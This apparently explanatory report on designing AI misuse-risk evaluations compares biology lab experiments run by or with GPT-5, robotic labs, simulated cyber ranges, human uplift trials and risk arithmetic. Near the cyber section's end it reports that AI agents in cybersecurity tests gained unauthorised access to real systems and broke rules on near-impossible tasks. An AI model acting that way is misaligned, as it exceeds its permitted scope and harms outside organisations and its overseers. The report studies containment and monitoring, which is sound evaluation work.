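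Picking the best of many single measurements also exaggerates improvements. Suppose none of the 44 changes had any effect and each measurement varied with a standard deviation of 30%. The highest of the 44 measurements would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change would appear about 66% better than the original. When the scientists retested their top eight, many showed smaller effects than before. The published gains come from later repeats, so this problem doesn't inflate them much. But GPT-5 had to plan each round from the unrepeated results, and OpenAI thinks one unreliable group of changes survived into later rounds because of occasional very high counts.

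The scientists repeated the final measurement but ran the search only once, so we don't know how often GPT-5 would find an improvement this large. No comparison group of scientists tried to improve the same procedure in the same number of attempts. An assessor therefore can't calculate the uplift ratio U or the synergy ratio S from the 79, which compares two procedures rather than two groups of people. The original procedure is popular partly because it is simple, and GPT-5 was free to make it more complicated. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the old one for most purposes.

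### What skilled staff contribute

Assessors should treat skilled staff as a separate condition from novices because skilled staff can repair a plan without noticing. If an instruction leaves out something that every biologist does, a biologist will do it anyway. Active Site's novices couldn't fill such gaps, whereas OpenAI's scientists started with a procedure that worked and knew how to perform it.

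Even clarifying questions can help a model. If a scientist asks whether the plan should say 5 minutes or 50, the question is a hint that one of the numbers looks odd. An assessor could record every such question and count how many led the model to change its plan.

The fixed prompts also limited what the scientists could contribute. OpenAI says the prompts kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas when it might have gained more by refining good ones. A scientist who could tell the model to improve its best idea so far might have achieved more. The study therefore tests GPT-5's plans when they are carried out competently, and it may underestimate what a skilled team working freely with GPT-5 could do.

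### One procedure performed by people and by a robot

The same project included a small test that changed only who did the work. Red Queen Bio and a partner, Robot on Rails, built a robot that accepts a procedure in plain English. A language model translates the text into actions, cameras locate the equipment, and a planning program works out the movements. The robot and the scientists each carried out both the original procedure and the best of GPT-5's first-round changes.

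The change improved the result 2.39-fold when people did the work and 2.13-fold when the robot did. With either procedure, however, the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. The ratios don't show this loss because it affected both procedures about equally. The ratio is enough to identify the better procedure, but the loss would matter to someone who needs a certain amount of product.

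Low counts also make small improvements harder to detect. Chance alone makes a count of N colonies vary by about √N, which is about 14 colonies (7%) for a count of 200 and about 4.5 (22%) for a count of 20. A robot that gets a tenth of the colonies therefore needs more repeats to reach the same certainty. The test also had no feedback loop, since the robot carried out existing plans and GPT-5 didn't revise anything in response to the results.

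### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a much larger project with Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robotic laboratory in Boston can take instructions remotely. GPT-5 had to find the mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients that would make a protein, without living cells, at the lowest cost per gram of protein. The DNA determines which protein the mixture makes. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure the amount by its brightness.

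GPT-5 chose the mixtures to test on plates, which are trays with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, alongside controls, so chance affected the measurements less than in the first project. Robots filled and read the plates, and the results went back to GPT-5 as a data file. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds and six months. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives a detailed account of 29,527 of them on 480 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

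Smith and colleagues write that people mostly just prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies. Their own account shows that people also

- set the goal and chose the test protein,
- wrote all the programs that controlled the robots,
- fixed the plate layout, the controls and the number of repeats,
- decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use, and which of its suggestions to buy,
- chose how to select among GPT-5's designs, in the last round with a scoring guide written by experts,
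- changed some stock solutions, the DNA and the way they made the extract,
- decided when GPT-5 would get new tools and more data, and
- set up the selection of promising mixtures for further tests, some of which they did by hand.

Even preparing and loading supplies took many people. According to the list of contributions, eight people loaded supplies and did manual experiments, eight made the extract, seven made the DNA and six monitored the laboratory remotely. No name appears in more than one group, so the total is 29 people.

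A checking program also helped GPT-5. Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates that the robots ran. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and the wells contained little besides sugar. But the program had already rejected designs that broke its rules, and the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail. The low error rate is therefore due to both GPT-5 and the checker, and a novice following a chatbot's advice has no such checker.

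GPT-5 detected one early problem from the data, but the staff had to find the physical cause and fix it. In its notes from the first round, GPT-5 wrote that results for the same mixture varied too much, in some cases by more than 40%. The staff tested the liquids by hand and found that the robots couldn't dispense some of them accurately. After they changed those liquids, the typical variation within a plate fell to 17%.

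### Why the largest jump has several possible causes

Costs fell and yields rose most sharply in the fourth round, but several things changed at about that time. GPT-5 had just gained a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, which is the change OpenAI's announcement emphasises. One of those papers described the recipe GPT-5 was meant to beat. GPT-5 also started receiving much more data, including raw readings, control results and records of handling errors. The staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract, and the team stopped using a second model to score GPT-5's designs.

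Better DNA and extract could raise the yield even if GPT-5 had learned nothing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the jump to all the changes together. One extra plate could have separated the materials from the designs, because it had room for 78 of the older mixtures made with the new DNA and extract. Suppose those mixtures had yielded 1 unit with the old materials and 2 with the new ones, while the new mixtures yielded 3. Then

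3/1 = (2/1) × (3/2),

so better materials would have doubled the yield, and better designs would have raised it by another half. Separating the effect of the computer from that of the paper would take more work. GPT-5 would have to design some plates with the computer but without the paper.

Before it read the paper, GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients that made the published recipe cheap. This is better evidence of the model's own knowledge than the jump in the fourth round.

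### Where the saving came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. The table splits the two headline figures into these parts. The cost of ingredients is calculated from the amounts Smith and colleagues report per gram.

| | Best published recipe | GPT-5's cheapest mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Extract and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
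| Other ingredients, per litre | about $140 | about $80 |
| Protein, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

The saving came about equally from a lower cost per litre and a higher yield. About five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less extract and DNA. The laboratory's standard set-up gave every mixture the same amounts of these two, so the staff, not GPT-5, apparently chose those amounts. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, which are cheap but affect the yield. It can be credited with mixtures that produced more protein with less extract and DNA, although the quality of the extract probably also helped.

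The $698 comes from another laboratory's publication. To compare the recipes alone, someone would have to make both in the same laboratory with the same batch of extract. Otherwise some of the 27% increase in yield could come from differences between the laboratories.

The $422 figure also depended on manual work. Robots screened the mixtures in plates, but people tested the best ones by hand in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the liquid. GPT-5's cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes and 0.29 in the 384-well plates. Another mixture also made 3.04 in tubes, but 0.72 in the plates. Robot results can therefore predict bench results poorly, even when both are real experiments.

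The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve others, it made enough of only six to see with a standard laboratory test. OpenAI and Ginkgo funded the work, and all the researchers were current or former employees. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2026) notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and reports that two Ginkgo founders think people still have to supply the right questions and constraints. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) cautions against crediting AI with all the gains.

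Neither OpenAI project tested another way of choosing the experiments. A standard search program with 30,000 attempts, or a team of biologists with the same robots, might also have found a cheaper mixture. The Ginkgo project shows that GPT-5 can run a very large search competently, but it doesn't show how much better GPT-5 is than the alternatives.

### AutoDNA

In AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents also write the programs that control the machines. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version, and *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. A user types a request, and six agents divide the work, which includes planning the experiment, searching the literature, checking supplies, writing code from the instruments' manuals, and scheduling the machines.

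In the longest demonstration, the agents stored a 46-byte sentence in DNA and read it back. They devised a code, had the machines make 78 short strands, and recovered the sentence exactly. In the 2025 version, this took 162.9 hours (almost seven days) and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments. People only replaced used-up supplies. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the published version needed 11,382 operations and that people also maintain the equipment.

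Each of the 9,365 steps was one command to an instrument, such as setting a temperature, so most weren't separate decisions. Completing them all still required great reliability. If each command had an independent one in 10,000 chance of ruining the run, the chance of finishing would be 0.9999^9365, or about 39%. Unless the team was lucky, the machines must have been more reliable than that or able to recover from errors. One completed run isn't enough to tell how often the system would succeed. The agents also reused a procedure for making DNA that they had developed in an earlier experiment.

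That earlier experiment is the source of the claim that AutoDNA matches experts. The agents adjusted the procedure over several rounds, and the share of strands that correctly gained each new letter rose from 93% to 98%. In a final test on an eight-letter strand, the share averaged 97.7% per letter. Small differences in this share compound because every letter has to be right. At 93% per letter, only 56% of eight-letter strands (0.93^8) would be correct, compared with 83% at 97.7%. Even at 97.7%, only about 10% of 100-letter strands would be correct.

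The 97.7% is close to a figure human researchers published in 2022. This shows that the agents can reach the level of experts, but the two groups didn't have the same starting point, equipment and number of attempts. The agents could also search the scientific literature, which by then included other people's work on the same problem.

Wu and colleagues did compare people and machines on a simpler task, a three-stage test for particular genetic sequences. The manual and automated readings of eight samples did not differ statistically significantly, and both methods found the same samples positive, but eight samples are too few to rule out small differences. The 2025 version also finished one set of experiments 3.6 times as fast by combining jobs as the same machines did by running them one after another, but this speedup was not measured against people.

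The agents caught some of their own mistakes. While preparing the three-stage test, the agent that writes code noticed that it had left out a step for moving liquid. Without the correction, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent could find this mistake by reading its code, but the agents hadn't solved a physical problem that caused most of the remaining errors in the DNA. Wu and colleagues suspect that tiny beads in the mixture were clumping together, and left the problem for future work.

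### What the demonstrations mean for risk

These projects show that a model can propose experiments, learn the results and improve on them when the task suits this approach. Each of the two OpenAI tasks had a single number to improve and produced results within a few days at most. Little was lost when an attempt failed, and the laboratory already had the equipment and trained staff. In the DNA-joining project, GPT-5 also started from a procedure that worked. A harmful project might offer few of these advantages. Its hardest part could be getting any result at all, as it was for most of Active Site's novices, and the model would have no simple number to track its progress.

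The Ginkgo project does include some evidence about how a model performs when it has little to start from. GPT-5 designed the first round without any example recipes, and its designs produced protein. A Ginkgo founder hadn't known whether they would produce any, according to Yellowstone Public Radio. But the laboratory had already supplied the extract, the DNA and a basic set of ingredients for every well.

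With robots, the user doesn't need manual skill, which would matter if more people gained access to them. A robotic laboratory still needs skilled staff, as the 29 people at Ginkgo show. Someone planning harm would have to build and run such a laboratory or use one where others prepare the materials and might ask questions. Access to a laboratory could therefore limit that person more than the quality of the model's plans does.

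Robots also create new problems with observing results. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of unnoticed failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples. If a robot's pipette draws up air instead of liquid, the log still records a successful transfer, and the model concludes that its recipe doesn't work. A technician would probably notice the empty tube, and a novice might too. The broken calendar program posed the same problem, but the laptop's owner could look at the screen.

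Mistakes can also enter when a person or software converts a written plan into machine commands. Jiang et al. (2026), who built a system called ProtoPilot, test this conversion with 294 tasks based on 98 established procedures. They use expert grading, checks that a device could run the result, and some real experiments. They reason that a plausible written procedure isn't enough if the quantities or the purpose of a step get lost in the conversion.

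A robotic laboratory may also misinterpret what it has made. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 *Nature* paper about the A-Lab in Berkeley, which had reportedly made dozens of new materials within days. The paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned its findings. An assessor should have an independent party confirm the product, as Active Site did.

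### A trial with three kinds of executor

None of these projects shows how much worse a model performs when a person carries out its experiments and relays the results. To measure that, assessors would need to give the same model the same task and vary only who or what carries out the experiments. DNA joining would be a suitable task because it is harmless, produces a numerical result and takes a day or two per round. The task may need to be simplified so that novices get at least some colonies.

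Novices, technicians and a robot would each carry out five rounds of nine experiments with the same equipment and materials. Without this limit, the robot could get better results simply by running thousands of experiments. The model should be told who is doing the work, because novices need more explanation than technicians. In every round, each of them would also perform the original procedure, to show how much of a poor result comes from general handling rather than the new plan.

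The novices and technicians should each be split into two groups. The model would receive only what the person reports in one group, and readings directly from instruments in the other. The robot's results always come from instruments, so it would add only one condition, for a total of five.

| Who does the work | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Novices | Their own reports |
| Novices | Instrument readings |
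| Technicians | Their own reports |
| Technicians | Instrument readings |
| Robot | Instrument readings |

Suppose the best procedure improves the colony count 8-fold for novices who report their own results, 24-fold for novices with instrument readings, and 32-fold for technicians with the same readings. The total difference is then

32/8 = (24/8) × (32/24),

or 4 = 3 × 1.33. In this example, poor reporting accounts for most of the loss, and a model that could read the instruments would help novices a great deal. If the middle figure were 10 instead of 24, reporting would account for little, and most of the loss would come from the novices' handling.

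The assessors would need to count the colonies each executor obtained and also have independent technicians repeat each final procedure without knowing who had worked on it. A novice might end up with an excellent procedure but few colonies, which would mean the model had planned well but the novice had carried out the plan poorly. The robot in OpenAI's study shows why both measures are necessary, since its ratios looked almost as good as people's while its counts were ten times lower.

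Each condition would need many complete runs, because the model may find a good idea in one run and miss it in the next. Let s be the typical variation between runs and d the smallest difference worth detecting, both on a logarithmic scale. The number of runs needed in each condition is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

This formula works like the one for Active Site's trial, except that it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because the test would look for a difference in either direction. If runs typically vary by a factor of 2.5, s is about 0.4, and for a twofold difference d is about 0.3. The test would then need 28 runs per condition, or 140 in total, before adjusting for multiple comparisons. If each round took two working days, a run of five rounds would take at most ten, compared with eight weeks for each participant in Active Site's trial.

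Novices would also improve with practice, so their fifth round would probably go better than their first even if the model's advice stayed the same. Assessors should keep this effect in the trial, because a person planning harm could practise too, but they should report each round separately. If novices were still catching up with technicians in the last round, five rounds would be too few to show how much they could improve.

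## Simulated computer networks that a model attacks directly

Biology assessors have to decide who will do the physical work, but breaking into a computer network involves none. An attacker types commands and reads the replies, and a model with a command line can do the same. A sandbox can also run the same operating systems and programs as a real company, so a mistaken command produces the same error message in the test as in an attack. That is why cyber assessors moved early to having models carry out attacks themselves. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a similar reason for cyber threats arriving sooner than others. It adds that developers can easily check whether code works, so training favours the skills an attacker needs.

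AISI began testing cyber abilities in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. The best models now pass nearly all of these. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that should take an expert more than eight hours. AISI has therefore added cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long series of steps.

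### A company network in 32 steps

One range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to take protected data from an internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

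Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this range. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the average of their two results, they would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. The newer version's results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", are stronger evidence. It finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

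By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the simulated network "The Last Ones", according to AISI results described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The network will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### What an unfinished attack shows

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, or about 220 over its ten attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged

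(220 − 96) / 7 ≈ 18 steps.

The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, so Mythos Preview's failed attempts got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Mythos Preview's lead came mostly from the three attempts in which it completed every step.

The 18 steps also suggest that the later steps are harder than the early ones. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and 30% of attempts finished, each step would succeed about 96.3% of the time, since 0.963^32 is about 0.30. Failed attempts would then end after about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's lasted longer. When comparing two models, a move from step 5 to step 10 is therefore probably not equal to a move from step 20 to step 25. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes a coarser score that groups the steps into nine milestones.

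A model can get stuck because it lacks the skill for one step, or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its records of progress don't show which of these happened. In that study, the openly available model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. An assessor could investigate by starting new attempts at the step where it stalled, with the earlier work already done. If the model then succeeded, its problem was probably keeping track of the plan.

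"Cooling Tower" is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so we can infer little from its failure about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Starting the model after that part would show what else it can do.

Unfinished attempts also matter when people work with models. As with the hints in LabBench, a specialist who can get a model past one difficult step might complete an attack that the model never finishes alone.

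### What the simulated network leaves out

The range has no defensive staff or software, and models face no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once someone has gained access to them. AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

Without defenders, an attacker can keep trying. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). AISI puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so trying again is cheap. On a real network, the first failed attempt might lead the owner to fix the weakness.

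Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and shut the attacker out. The attacker would get through all of them undetected only 19% of the time (0.95^32), and a 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%.

Models may also be improving faster at attacking than at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on short network-attack challenges. On evasion challenges, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular judges that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

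AISI is building ranges with active defences. These will be more realistic, but their results will be harder to interpret because they will depend on how good the defenders are. If the defenders are people, assessors will have to recruit them and allow for differences in skill, which they had avoided by having the model attack directly.

### People with chatbots, then an agent on the same challenges

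Researchers have compared people with and without chatbots on cyber tasks since at least June 2023, when participants in the experiment in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) used either ChatGPT or search engines. The best controlled study so far is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

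Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, about 40 novices would have had AI and about 40 would not, and the margin of error on the 18-point gain could be as large as 22 points. As with Active Site's laboratory trial, the result can't rule out a useful benefit.

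The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think access to AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. In Active Site's trial, too, more people with access to models started the tasks than people without.

Among participants who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures are weaker evidence than the completion rates because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, the novices who finished with AI would not be comparable to those who finished without it, even though the original groups were assigned at random.

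Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards on, whereas AISI has usually switched off the developers' misuse filters in its cyber tests.

RAND later gave the same challenges to newer models that could act directly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process froze.

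This comparison has the same limitation as Project Fetch, because the models changed along with the human involvement. RAND doesn't report how the 2025 models would have done alone, or how novices would do with the 2026 agents. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible given how little the researchers had to do, but they could recognize a frozen process, which a novice might not be able to do.

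At least one result also depended on progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved the second model time and money. The researchers treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an attack. It is also a problem for the test, because the second model didn't have to do the whole task. Assessors need to restore the target to its original state before each attempt.

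A much larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition in November 2025 in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight worked on the same 36 challenges (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*). Mitchell's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but that less skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

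In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more. One possible explanation is that a chatbot can teach a novice the basics, while directing several agents and checking their work requires experience. But the competition can't establish this, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been more capable. Hack The Box, which organised the competition, sells cybersecurity training.

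Evidence from actual misuse doesn't show that direct execution attracts more dangerous people. Anthropic studied attackers who used Claude and found no correlation between how much risk they posed and whether they used a chat window, Claude Code or a direct software connection. The least skilled attackers used about 16 attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Attackers who escaped notice may be different, so the study is limited evidence about attackers in general.

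### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's real network of about 8,000 computers. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers also built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate component checks their findings. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only the first ten hours.

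Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for how serious the weakness was. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reported findings that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
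| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have been second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty alone. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But each version was scored on a single run, and the best professional had studied the network before the official start. The agents reported more false findings than the professionals and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and screen.

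GPT-5's score depended heavily on the harness. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 19.4 in CyAgent, and zero in two other harnesses, one of which refused the task while the other stalled early. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Results on these short challenges therefore did not show that GPT-5 would score nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent on a large network. An assessor who tests a model only in a simple harness could miss much of what an attacker could do with a better one.

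Lin and colleagues didn't test professionals working with ARTEMIS, so their study can't show whether people would have improved ARTEMIS's results. No published study appears to have tested people alone, people with a model and that same model alone on the same cyber tasks, though RAND's two studies come closest.

### When a test reaches real systems

A model that acts directly can attack the wrong target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

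Government testers had the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The rates, about 8% for AISI and 0.004% for Anthropic, aren't comparable because AISI's comes from one difficult test with internet access, while Anthropic's covers many kinds of test. Anthropic's much lower rate still resulted in three break-ins because developers run so many tests.

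All three organisations are changing how they test. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests, but its staff must now justify it each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Because nearly impossible tasks may lead models to break rules, it is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. Anthropic is expanding its monitoring and checking outside testing companies more rigorously.

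These changes can also affect scores. AISI had allowed internet access partly because a human attacker would have it, and models used it to download tools. A model tested without internet access may score lower than last year's model even if it is no less capable. Assessors should rerun an older model under the new restrictions to keep results comparable.

More realistic environments give better evidence about what a model could do in an attack, but they make a containment failure more harmful. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, and that after the recent failures they should not. It wants assessors to state the limits of their tests instead of presenting a score as a complete measure of risk. This is sensible, but assessors still have to decide which kinds of realism to give up.

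Some kinds need no outside connection. Assessors can put defenders, alerts and security software inside a closed network, and load in advance any tools the model needs. They can also test a model on a copy of a real system. AISI staff used models to look for faulty settings in a staging version of its research platform (a copy for trying out changes) and found several real problems. Such a copy contains mistakes that nobody would think to put in a simulation, and it is reasonably safe if none of its passwords work on the live system. But defences make the task harder, and if AISI is right about nearly impossible tasks, a harder test needs stronger containment even when it adds no outside connection.

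Other kinds of realism can't be achieved without the risk. Many real attacks involve deceiving someone, and assessors can't test a model on members of the public. They could use volunteers, but these expect to be deceived and may be more suspicious than usual. Simulated people are safer, though simulated patients and customers were poor substitutes for real ones.

Assessors can also use a live system and watch the model closely. In the university study, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went beyond the permitted systems. This worked for a handful of runs, but watching 122 runs of ten hours each would take one person about 30 working weeks. Large tests need automatic monitoring, which assessors should try on a closed network first.

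## Which design best estimates risk

An assessor can measure the effect of putting a person in the feedback loop only by comparing conditions that use the same model and task. The table shows how close the main studies came to this.

| Study | Who acted | Who observed | Same model and task in each condition? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK medical advice | The public or the model, by answering | The public, or nobody when the model had the full text | Yes | Conditions named, service chosen |
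| Written biology questions | Novices or the model, by answering | Novices, who could paste in the question | Same tasks, but novices could combine several models | Correct answers |
| τ²-bench | A simulated customer or the model | Whoever operated the phone | Yes | Phones repaired |
| METR's 2025 developer trial and follow-up | Developers with AI tools, then an agent | Developers, then the harness | Related models, some of the same tasks | Hours for developers, tests passed for the agent |
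| Active Site's laboratory trial | Novices | Novices | Same tasks, but no model-alone condition | Laboratory tasks completed |
| Project Fetch | Two teams, then the model | The teams, then the harness | Mostly the same tasks, but a newer model | Minutes |
| SciGym | The model, through a simulator | The simulator | No human condition | Reactions found |
| GPT-5 and DNA joining | Scientists | Scientists | One model, no other planner | Colonies |
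| GPT-5 and protein production | Robots and staff | Instruments and staff | One model, whose tools changed midway | Cost per gram |
| AISI's simulated networks | The model | The harness | Same task for every model, no human condition | Steps completed |
| RAND's two cyber studies | People with chatbots, then agents | People, then the harness | Same challenges, but newer models | Attacks completed |

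Only the medical study and τ²-bench changed who acted while keeping the model and the task the same, and neither involved physical work. So no study supplies all the success rates an assessor would need for even one dangerous task. By writing the risk as a sum, the assessor can see which of the missing rates matter most.

### Adding up the risk

Would-be attackers differ in skill and in the kind of AI access they have. The average amount that AI adds to their chance of success is

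R = Σ wᵢⱼ × (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ₀),

where the sum covers every combination of a kind of person i and a kind of access j. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of attackers in that combination, pᵢⱼ is their chance of success, and pᵢ₀ is the chance for the same kind of person without AI.

Take an invented example with only one kind of person. Of these attackers, 90% have only a chatbot and 10% have a model that can act directly. They succeed 1% of the time without AI, 2% with chat and 20% with direct execution. Then

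R = 0.9 × (2 − 1) + 0.1 × (20 − 1) = 0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8 percentage points.

A chat-only trial would measure an increase of 1 point, and a trial of direct execution would measure 19. Each result would be correct for its own condition, but applying either to all attackers would give an estimate far from the actual R of 2.8. About two-thirds of the added risk comes from the 10% of attackers with direct execution. If the proportion of attackers with direct execution rose to 30%, R would rise to 6.4 points even if no model improved.

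No capability test can measure the shares. Developers can learn from their records only about misuse they detect, and they can't see what people do with downloaded models. Safeguards also create different kinds of access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

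Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, the older Opus 5 answers instead. An attacker therefore has access to only the older model unless they get around the block. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If the extra requests it now answers are all harmless, the share of attackers with access to each model stays the same. If some aren't, R rises even if every measured success rate is unchanged.

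The sum also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. Suppose 100 people would make an attempt without AI, and 1 would succeed. With AI and the shares in the first example, 3.8 of the same 100 would succeed, or 2.8 more. If AI encouraged another 100 people to try, with the same chance of success, there would be 7.6 successes, or 6.6 more than without AI. This effect could be large, because people with models seemed more ready to get started in both Active Site's trial and RAND's cyber trial. To estimate harm, an assessor must also multiply each combination by the damage a success would do.

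### Why trials with people matter

Trials with people account for the help that is lost between a model's answer and a finished job, as it would be in a real attempt. In METR's post on lessons from Active Site's trial, Luca Righetti notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether models like it would help a novice do the work, and the trial's results surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. Righetti says several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also settled a dispute about how well novices do without AI, so researchers can use that baseline to plan later trials.

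But a trial measures a model together with its users at one moment, and both can improve after that. People may need months to learn what a model is good at, and other developers may take as long to build useful tools around it. Righetti therefore thinks trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, though he says nobody yet knows whether they do. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti calls trial results perhaps "first among equals" and wants policymakers to consider other evidence too.

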